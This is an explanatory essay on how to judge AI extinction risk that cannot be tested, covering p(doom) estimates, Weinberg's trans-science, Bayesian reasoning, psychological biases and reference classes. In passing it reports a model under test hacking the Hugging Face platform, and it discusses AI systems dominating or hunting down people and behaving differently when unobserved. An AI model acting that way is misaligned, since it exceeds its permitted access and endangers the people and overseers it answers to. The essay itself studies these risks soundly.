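# Judging Extinction Risks That Cannot Be Tested: Does a Near-Term Threat Change the Standard of Evidence?

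## What is being asked, and what makes a risk hard to test?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers' lists of such risks usually include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, but the evidence for them varies greatly. Geologists can count craters to estimate how often asteroids strike, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. A risk is hard to test when researchers cannot check its probability through repeated trials, past frequencies or a safe full-scale experiment. People still have to judge such risks, and this is harder when the threat is near-term, meaning that it could arrive within years or a few decades, possibly before there is decisive evidence about it.

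AI became the best-known case of both in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human values, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He rated the risk from existing models as low but worried about their successors.

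Two more estimates followed in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but set no date. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reported that Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the risk of AI killing humanity at one in three over ten years.

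Such a number is informally called p(doom), but people use the term for different outcomes. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, compares Hubinger's new figure with an earlier one of about 80%. The difference need not mean that Hubinger had a change of mind, because the old figure was for "existential risk from AI", a wider outcome than everyone dying within ten years, and "more than 10%" is only a lower bound. The time frame can also change when an estimate is repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) turned "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which cuts the window by more than half.

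Critics attacked the probability estimates themselves. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Wright found no formula behind any of the figures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by tying their forecasts to objective measures, setting deadlines and waiting. Waiting is a poor way to test a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

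All this makes the number less credible but doesn't change the danger itself. A figure with no method behind it may be far too high or far too low. How probable the catastrophe is and how much evidence people should have before they act against it are separate questions. On the first, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. But he considers the stakes high enough that he wants as many people as possible to think about the risk, and he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute on that basis.

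### How a risk can resist testing

The most obvious obstacle is that extinction happens at most once. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on many different days can check whether it rained on about one in ten of them. Extinction forecasts cannot be checked this way, and because no one would survive to record an extinction, survival is the only outcome that can ever be recorded. Carl Sagan wrote that apocalyptic claims in general "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) quote him at the start of *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, their survey of how researchers put numbers on such dangers.

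AI risk is also hard to test because the dangerous system doesn't exist yet. Scribner notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the day could not cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger would presumably agree. People disagree about how far the results of tests on present models carry over to much more capable ones. They also disagree about how far results carry over from sealed environments, where a system has fewer opportunities than it would have outside.

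An estimate can also change the risk it estimates. Beard and colleagues observe that people who take a threat seriously may work harder to prevent it. A forecast that was right when it was made can then look wrong afterwards. Turner said of his own one-in-three estimate, "It depends on what we do next."

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds a complaint about vagueness. He treats risk as the hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In many of the AI scenarios, he argues, people are killed by an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and whether those could kill everyone is a question for virologists and scholars of nuclear war. He means this as a criticism, but it also partly helps, because a vague, untestable risk may contain narrower questions that can be tested. It helps less with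 the scenario in which AI systems come to dominate people for purposes of their own, though Benthall thinks social scientists could say more about that than they have.

Asteroid impact shows what a better-supported estimate looks like. Human extinction by asteroid is just as unprecedented, but smaller bodies hit the Earth all the time, and thousands of these impacts show that bigger bodies hit less often, by a fairly regular factor. Researchers can fit a curve to the small events and extend it to the large ones. To take invented round numbers, suppose a ten-metre body arrives once in ten years and each tenfold increase in diameter makes arrivals 200 times rarer. A ten-kilometre body, three steps up, then arrives about once in 80 million years. Researchers can also calculate the energy of a large impact, because the same physical laws apply to small and large rocks, and astronomers can search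 the sky for big objects on a collision course.

Beard and colleagues found researchers using past frequencies in this way for asteroids, supervolcanoes and space weather, and extending curves from small events to large ones for solar flares and biological attacks. They note that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried the historical approach on AI failures without producing a probability. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why. One of its models, while under test, had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This is surely evidence of something, but nobody has a curve relating such incidents to larger ones. Harford is more hopeful that small, observable losses might tell us about large ones. They will if an AI catastrophe would be a larger version of an ordinary AI accident, but they could be a poor guide if it would need abilities that no current system has.

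### Weinberg's trans-science

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gave the name "trans-scientific" to questions of fact that can be "asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science".

Weinberg's opening example was radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then allowed, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting so small a rise at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice, so the experiment is possible in principle but impractical. This figure is consistent with one in Weinberg's footnote, where he raises the dose about thirtyfold and the number of mice needed drops to some 10 million. The required sample is inversely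 proportional to the square of the effect, and 8 billion divided by 900 is about 9 million.

Weinberg also discussed a different case, reactor accidents. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by drawing a tree of component failures and combining their probabilities, and got about one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted the result because nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor could fail. Checking it directly might mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He thought all large engineering projects had a milder version of this problem, because nobody builds a full-scale prototype of something like the Aswan Dam to find its faults, as a manufacturer can with a jet engine.

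In the mid-1980s, Weinberg checked a related estimate against experience in *Science and Its Limits*. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen had put the chance of a core melt, a less extreme event than the catastrophe in the 1972 paper, at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The core at Three Mile Island melted after only 700 reactor-years of experience with that general type of reactor, but another 1,500 reactor-years then passed without a melt. Weinberg concluded that time gradually removes the uncertainty about accident rates. The world's light-water reactors reached the year 2000 without another core melt, but three melted in a single accident at Fukushima in 2011. Experience, including these melts, has moved his question a good part of the way from trans-science into science. We cannot learn about the risk of human extinction this way, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from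 it.

A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The objection is fair, and it applies to AI. Researchers can work on the hard question of whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, but no one will ever measure the long-run frequency of AI-caused extinctions.

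Weinberg also noticed that people can sometimes make a trans-scientific dispute less important without resolving it. By 1972 engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the original standards permitted. At that level the dispute over low doses lost most of its importance, even though nobody had run the experiment on 8 billion mice needed to settle it.

### Credences and evidence

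Beard and colleagues distinguish two notions of probability. One is based on how often something has happened over many repetitions. The other is a degree of belief, or credence, which a person revises as evidence comes in. A P(doom) figure like 10% can only be a credence, because frequencies can't establish it.

A credence has to start somewhere. A common starting point is a base rate, meaning how often an event of some kind has happened among comparable cases; the set of comparable cases is the reference class. A person's credence before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them, and it is simplest in odds (a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9):

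posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false.

Weinberg's reactors illustrate how two observations can move a credence a long way, first up and then down. Suppose only two core-melt rates are possible, Rasmussen's one in 20,000 per reactor-year and a pessimist's one in 1,000, and that the pessimistic rate starts with odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%. A melt within the first 700 reactor-years has a probability of about 50% on the pessimistic rate and about 3.4% on Rasmussen's. The likelihood ratio is roughly 15, so a melt in that period raises the odds of the pessimistic rate to about 1.5 to 1, or 59%. The next 1,500 reactor-years pass without a melt, which is about four times less probable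 on the pessimistic rate, and the credence falls to about 26%. This calculation ignores Weinberg's caution that the Three Mile Island reactor differed from those Rasmussen had studied.

Suppose two people disagree about the probability of extinction by AI within some fixed period, one putting it at 1% and the other at 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move them to about 3% and 75%, so they would still disagree. Evidence with a ratio of 10,000 would put both at 99% or above, but for a hard-to-test risk, evidence that strong may not appear until the event itself. Beard and colleagues conclude that priors matter a great deal here, though they hardly matter in most of science because data eventually outweigh them. Differences in priors probably explain much of the spread in p(doom) figures.

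A credence alone isn't enough to decide what to do. Many people decide by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 million has an expected value of minus £1,000, so by this rule it's worth paying £500 to remove the risk, even though the loss will almost certainly never happen.

### Three readings of the question

Does a near-term threat change the standard of evidence? People who argue about this often have different questions in mind:

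(a) Should a threat's nearness and finality lower the amount of evidence required?

(b) Does nearness limit what evidence anyone can get in time?

(c) Does the existence of one near-term threat change how people should assess another?

On (a), high stakes have been used to argue for both stricter and looser standards of evidence. Sagan held that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims because so much depends on them. Others take the same stakes as a reason to act sooner, on less evidence. The two positions may not conflict, since someone can demand strong evidence before believing that extinction is likely and still take precautions while it is merely possible. Weinberg opposed a special "regulatory science" with easier rules of proof, and in *Science and Its Limits* he advised regulators to recast their questions so that policy didn't depend on unanswerable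 ones. In *Science and speculation*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that science's cautious rules about evidence have a serious chance of getting people killed in the case of AI, but she suspects that a general loosening would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI regulation.

Reading (b) concerns the supply of evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and Cotra estimates that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. With AI, there may not be that much time. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two". Researchers already struggle to keep pace. Cotra describes a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced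 programmers down slightly. When her colleagues turned to newer tools, the design stopped working because participants dropped out or switched tasks for fear of being put in the group without AI. None of this makes catastrophe more probable, but a short deadline is a reason to expect little evidence whether or not the danger is real.

As for (c), Harford worries that people absorbed by AI may stop paying attention to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This is a concern about priorities, because the shift in attention doesn't change how probable the other dangers are, at least until neglect starts to affect them. Threats can also be causally connected. If AI makes it easier to design a lethal virus, then judging the risk from AI partly involves judging the risk of pandemics. The stronger public health institutions that Benthall calls for would reduce the danger whether or not an AI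 had designed the virus.

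## How do people judge dangers they have never experienced?

Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people judging its probability must rely on something other than memory, such as a story about how it might happen or a number someone else has published. Psychologists have studied how people handle both. Many of their experiments involved students, personality sketches and small bets, but they found mistakes that could easily affect a p(doom) estimate, some by raising it and others by lowering it.

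### Ignoring the base rate

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports a study in which 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy-minded man with a dull writing style, a taste for corny puns and little sympathy for other people. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% put computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had guessed that humanities and education had about three times as many students. Another group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and their rankings matched the likelihood rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). Yet the psychology students expected predictions based on the kind of personality test behind the sketch to pick the right field only 23% of the time.

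In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate outright. They told 85 people that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a man is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the second group (7/3 divided by 3/7), however informative his description is. If the correct estimate for a description is 50% in the first group, it is therefore about 84% in the second. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

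Both groups typically gave the right answers, 30% and 70%, when they had no description. But when they read a description of "Dick" that revealed nothing about his job, both groups typically answered 50%. The uninformative description led people to drop a base rate they would otherwise have used.

This mistake can be very large when the danger is rare. Suppose that a danger is real in 1 case out of 1,000, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and 90 of those show the sign. The other 99,900 are false, but 4,995 of them show it too. So the sign appears 5,085 times, and the danger is real in only 90 of them:

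P(danger | sign) = 90 / 5,085 ≈ 1.8%

In odds, this is 1/999 × 0.90/0.05 = 18/999, or a probability of about 1.8%. Someone who considers only how well the sign fits the danger might answer 90%, about fifty times too high. Someone who ignores the sign because most alarms are false is also wrong, since the sign makes the danger almost eighteen times more probable. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the same sign would bring the probability to 67%. The answer depends heavily on the base rate, and people disagree about which one applies to AI.

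A vivid story about AI killing everyone may affect readers much as the sketch of Tom W. affected the students. The story fits extinction well because its author wrote it to end that way, and it's easy to mistake a good fit for a high probability. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how added detail makes this mistake worse, even though Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning of extinction by AI. In one experiment he cites, professional analysts rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, while a second group rated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. In another experiment, business students bound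 for Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home but $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip.

Yudkowsky points out that the same mistake makes detailed reassurances more convincing than they should be. If humanity's safety depends on seven independent safeguards all holding, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all seven hold is 48%, which is lower than people tend to guess.

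### Treating a clean record as proof of safety

The opposite error is to treat the absence of past disasters as proof that none will happen. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most exposed to Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, think this long quiet spell helps explain why people stay. They illustrate it with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run of the same outcome will continue. After 20 quiet years, the formula gives at least a 99.9% chance that tomorrow will be quiet, but only about a two-in-three chance that the next ten years will all be quiet.

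Hertwig and Wulff also consider a vaccine that causes seizures in 2 out of 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one case. A doctor who has given 1,000 without a seizure has learned little, because about 82% of doctors who give that many would see none.

Yudkowsky cites research showing that people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees make floods less frequent, but people then take fewer precautions, and each flood does so much more damage that average yearly damage rises. He suspects that people similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

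### Reading the odds and sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how experience changes people's response to rare events. They asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew one outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

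One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes instead. Those who read the odds chose as if the rare loss were more likely than it was, while those who sampled chose as if it were less likely.

Much of the explanation is that the samplers had seen too few outcomes. They typically drew about 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons. In a similar problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 out of 25 students never saw the win. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's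 sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

Later studies mostly confirmed the gap, but its size varies a lot. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On one common measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it nearly vanished when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause, though some of the gap remained when the samples closely matched the true odds.

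Experience may also help people use base rates. Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which doctors used base rates well when they had learned them from their own patients, but poorly when they had read them as numbers. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had already asked whether people neglect base rates in general or only when they picture the problem in a certain way. They argued that in the engineer-lawyer problem, it is crucial that people understand that the descriptions are a random sample. People can't learn a base rate for human extinction from experience.

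The experiments don't show that people who read p(doom) figures overweight them or that everyone else underweights the danger. The students in Haifa read the true odds, whereas nobody knows whether a published p(doom) is close to correct. Hertwig and Wulff call research on the description-experience gap "mute" about cases where people have neither experience nor a sound description, and extinction by AI is probably closer to those cases than to a gamble with stated odds. They also report that a warning carries more weight at the start of a decision than after a run of safe experiences. If that holds for AI, warnings will lose force as people keep using chatbots without harm.

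### Memory, fear and the number of deaths

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched the selective coverage of deaths in two newspapers. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that more people carry earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and the share then falls steadily as memories fade.

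Availability could bias judgements of extinction in either direction. People have no past cases to remember, which should make extinction seem unlikely. But they can remember films and detailed scenarios, which could make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people who imagined an event, such as being arrested for armed robbery, then rated it as more likely.

When a danger arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is, a tendency Sunstein calls probability neglect. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) reports an experiment by Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students would pay four times more to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also found that people offered no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk when the risk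 was ten times greater.

Sunstein thinks probability neglect can lead to indifference as well as panic, because people may treat a real but modest risk as zero. He makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, in which people "might do well to focus on the worst case". If Gold and Wright are right that p(doom) figures have no basis, this exception may cover AI.

The number of victims can also affect people's judgments less than one might expect. Yudkowsky observes that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. This is an anecdote, but Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) measured something related in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked Americans how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became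 society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among others who first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5%.

The comparison made people more sensitive to scale, but not in proportion to the deaths. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of that city. Someone who considered only the number of deaths, and would give the city top priority if its destruction were certain, should give extinction top priority at a probability of about 0.01%. People may have good reasons not to count this way. Still, lowering the stated threshold did not detectably change how they divided resources between extinction risks and problems like healthcare and homelessness, so the threshold probably didn't guide their priorities.

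People's estimates of the probability of extinction were not very stable. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate for this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, a difference that could be due to chance. In a further experiment, Americans who took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value gave a median estimate of 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no lesson. The two groups' thresholds and priorities were about the same.

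### Extinction compared with near-extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how bad people think extinction would be, not how probable they think it is. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those who did whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

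Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction removes the whole human future, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert and colleagues found that most did. They split 1,251 British participants between five versions of the question, and only 23% of those given the basic version found extinction uniquely bad. The other versions replaced humans with zebras, replaced death with sterility, added a reminder of the long-term consequences, or added a very long and happy future for survivors. The researchers also gave all five versions to 855 Americans, and gave the basic and happy-future versions to Oxford students and to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

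| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the future that extinction would remove. The zebra and reminder results support this, as does the British result for sterility, though the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

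The majority didn't necessarily make a mistake. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can reasonably say that the first 80% of deaths matter more than the last 20%. The version with the happy future also does more than give people a reminder, because it tells them that the future will be wonderful, which nobody knows. The last group in the table had only 71 people, whom the researchers selected for their commitment to the cause.

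### What a bias implies about the risk

People who doubt the danger from AI can blame vivid stories for other people's fear, and people who fear it can blame the lack of a past disaster for other people's calm. Both may be right about the psychology, but neither explanation settles how large the risk is. Kahneman and Tversky could call an average estimate of 55% a mistake because they had specified the numbers of engineers and lawyers, and Hertwig and colleagues knew the odds behind each button. Nobody knows the correct probability of extinction by AI, so we can't use these experiments to work out how far a given p(doom) is off.

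Finding a bias can still change how much weight to give someone's opinion. Suppose a reader finishes a frightening scenario believing there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and would have believed this whether or not AI was dangerous. Her alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so other people should not raise their own credences because of it, or lower them because her reasoning was poor. An engineer's calm is not evidence either if the engineer would have felt calm in both cases. To justify changing a credence, someone has to examine the danger itself, for example by asking whether each step of the scenario could happen.

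## What does the absence of a past catastrophe show?

Humanity has never gone extinct, which is some evidence that it won't do so soon. Statisticians can calculate how much a record without disasters should lower the probability of one, but they first have to decide what to count. Counting 200,000 years without an extinction gives a very different probability from counting ten kinds of dangerous invention without one.

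### The arithmetic of zero events

One method is Laplace's rule of succession, the formula behind the forecast for Vesuvius. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial, and that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

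To see why, imagine throwing balls at a line so that each is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The first ball sets a mark. Every later throw is a trial, and the event happens if the ball lands to the left of the mark. Because the mark is in a random place, the chance of landing to its left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n trials there are n + 1 balls on the line, which divide it into n + 2 gaps. The gaps differ in size, but to someone who knows only the order of the balls, the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. If s balls lie to the left of the mark, then s + 1 of the gaps do too, and the chance that the next ball lands there is (s + 1)/(n + 2). When the event has never happened, s is 0 and the rule gives 1/(n + 2).

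The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a single estimate. If the chance per trial is p, the probability of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n. To find the limit, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a drug has caused no seizures in 300 patients, the upper limit on the chance of a seizure is about 1 in 100 per patient. If the chance were any higher, the probability of seeing no seizures in 300 patients would be less than 5%. The true chance may be far below the limit.

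Both rules need a number of trials, and human history can be divided into trials in several ways. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) went through a list of historic inventions and selected those for which he could describe how they might lead to something like extinction. His figures imply about 91 such inventions, or about 10 if similar ones are grouped together.

| Unit | Units survived | Chance for the next unit (Laplace) | 95% upper limit |
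|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0015% |
| Century | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Threatening invention | 91 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Kind of threatening invention | 10 | 8.3% | 26% |

Switching from years to centuries makes almost no difference, because 0.0005% a year is about 0.05% a century. Switching from centuries to kinds of invention multiplies the estimate by more than 160. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the danger is spread evenly over time, as someone who counts years assumes, or arrives with new technology, as someone who counts inventions assumes.

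The starting assumption also matters when the record is short. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's assumption that all chances are equally likely. It gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1. With no events in n trials, it gives 1/(2n + 2), so his estimate for the next kind of threatening invention is about 4.5%, compared with 8.3% under Laplace's assumption. With no trials, both formulas give 50%, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

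### How humanity's age limits natural risks

Years are a reasonable unit for natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to set an upper limit on their combined risk. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a high value of μ would make surviving that long very improbable.

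Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each possible extinction rate with a very low one of 1 in 100 million per year. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is ten times less probable at a rate of about 1 in 87,000 per year than at the low rate, so they have modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000. Survival is a million times less probable at about 1 in 14,000, so they are nearly certain that the true rate is below that. The rule of three gives a limit between these two, 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the modest-confidence limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

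The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a list of natural hazards, which could have gaps like the lists of reactor failures that Weinberg distrusted. Humanity has survived the hazards nobody has thought of as well as the familiar ones.

Other evidence is consistent with the limit. The highest estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals that the three researchers cite is 1.8 per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. The typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. Counting smaller ones, there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions seem to be an exception, since they happen about every 17,000 years by a recent estimate, but an eruption on that scale need not threaten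 the species. People in South Africa were thriving before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago.

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress, so it does not cover new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 of humanity's 200,000 years, and AI that far surpasses people does not exist yet. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, then by his estimate the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit for all natural causes together.

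The natural record is still somewhat useful where technology makes an old danger worse. If someone puts the chance that a natural disease will wipe out humanity at 1 in 1,000 per year, modern conditions such as air travel must have made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous than the most cautious limit allows, and 870 times more dangerous than the tightest one allows. A reader can ask that person what has changed that much. AI has no earlier level of risk to use for such a comparison.

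### Which past cases resemble AI?

If years are the wrong unit for AI, people need some other set of comparable cases. Freitas-Groff tried several. Depending on which sets he used and how he combined them, the prior probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives the figures for each set, which cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so they fit the 2070 date only if it arrives soon.

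| Reference class | Cases behind the estimate | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Other species that died out as a result | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | No extinctions so far, combined with a prior | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, medicines and meat | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Harmful incidents, extended to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
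| Known threats to humanity | Estimates for asteroids, biological attacks and others | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

The top class has an average more than 1,000 times that of the bottom class. Freitas-Groff gives the top class the most weight because he thinks most arguments for fearing superhuman AI are about intelligence in general, so they ought to hold for intelligent animals too. If greater intelligence leads a newcomer to take over resources and push others aside, we should see this in what humans did to other species.

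Extinctions have followed the arrival of an intelligent species, but the base rate depends on which species one counts. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so if humans are the only relevant newcomer, the rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, all of them clever, and as far as anyone knows the other seven haven't wiped out any species. Dividing by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Which rate to use depends on whether chimpanzees and lemurs are enough like superhuman AI to be counted.

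In the online discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that the best comparison is with other human species, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and land. Freitas-Groff replied that of about 18 such species, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of us, which is close to 6%. He left this comparison out because the causes are too uncertain. Many of the others may have disappeared because of changes in climate, and some interbred with *Homo sapiens*, which he did not count as extinction.

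The class of known threats gives a much lower figure, partly because it's hard to kill everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. This is a good reason to start with a low probability for any proposed cause of extinction. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system with a reason to kill people might look for survivors. Freitas-Groff therefore expects this class to give too low a figure for AI, although he adds that these threats have been better checked than AI, which could make the figure too high.

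The remaining classes are weaker. He calls the class of existing AI systems uninformative for extinction, because at most a few dozen incidents had involved deaths and there is no sound way to extrapolate from so few cases to the deaths of eight billion people. The product figures show how often manufacturers sell something with a serious fault, but a recalled car is very different from a machine that ends humanity.

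The choice of averaging method alone changes the result more than a hundredfold. Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted average is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which is less affected by a few high values, is about 0.03%.

Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other with its own favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff accepts some of the criticism but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a given number. That seems right. Turner's estimate of one in three over ten years is well above every average in the table, so it must depend mainly on claims about AI itself, or on a strong version of the comparison with humans and large animals. A confident estimate of one in a million would also need special reasons. Freitas-Groff offered these priors as a starting point, and his own final estimates were higher.

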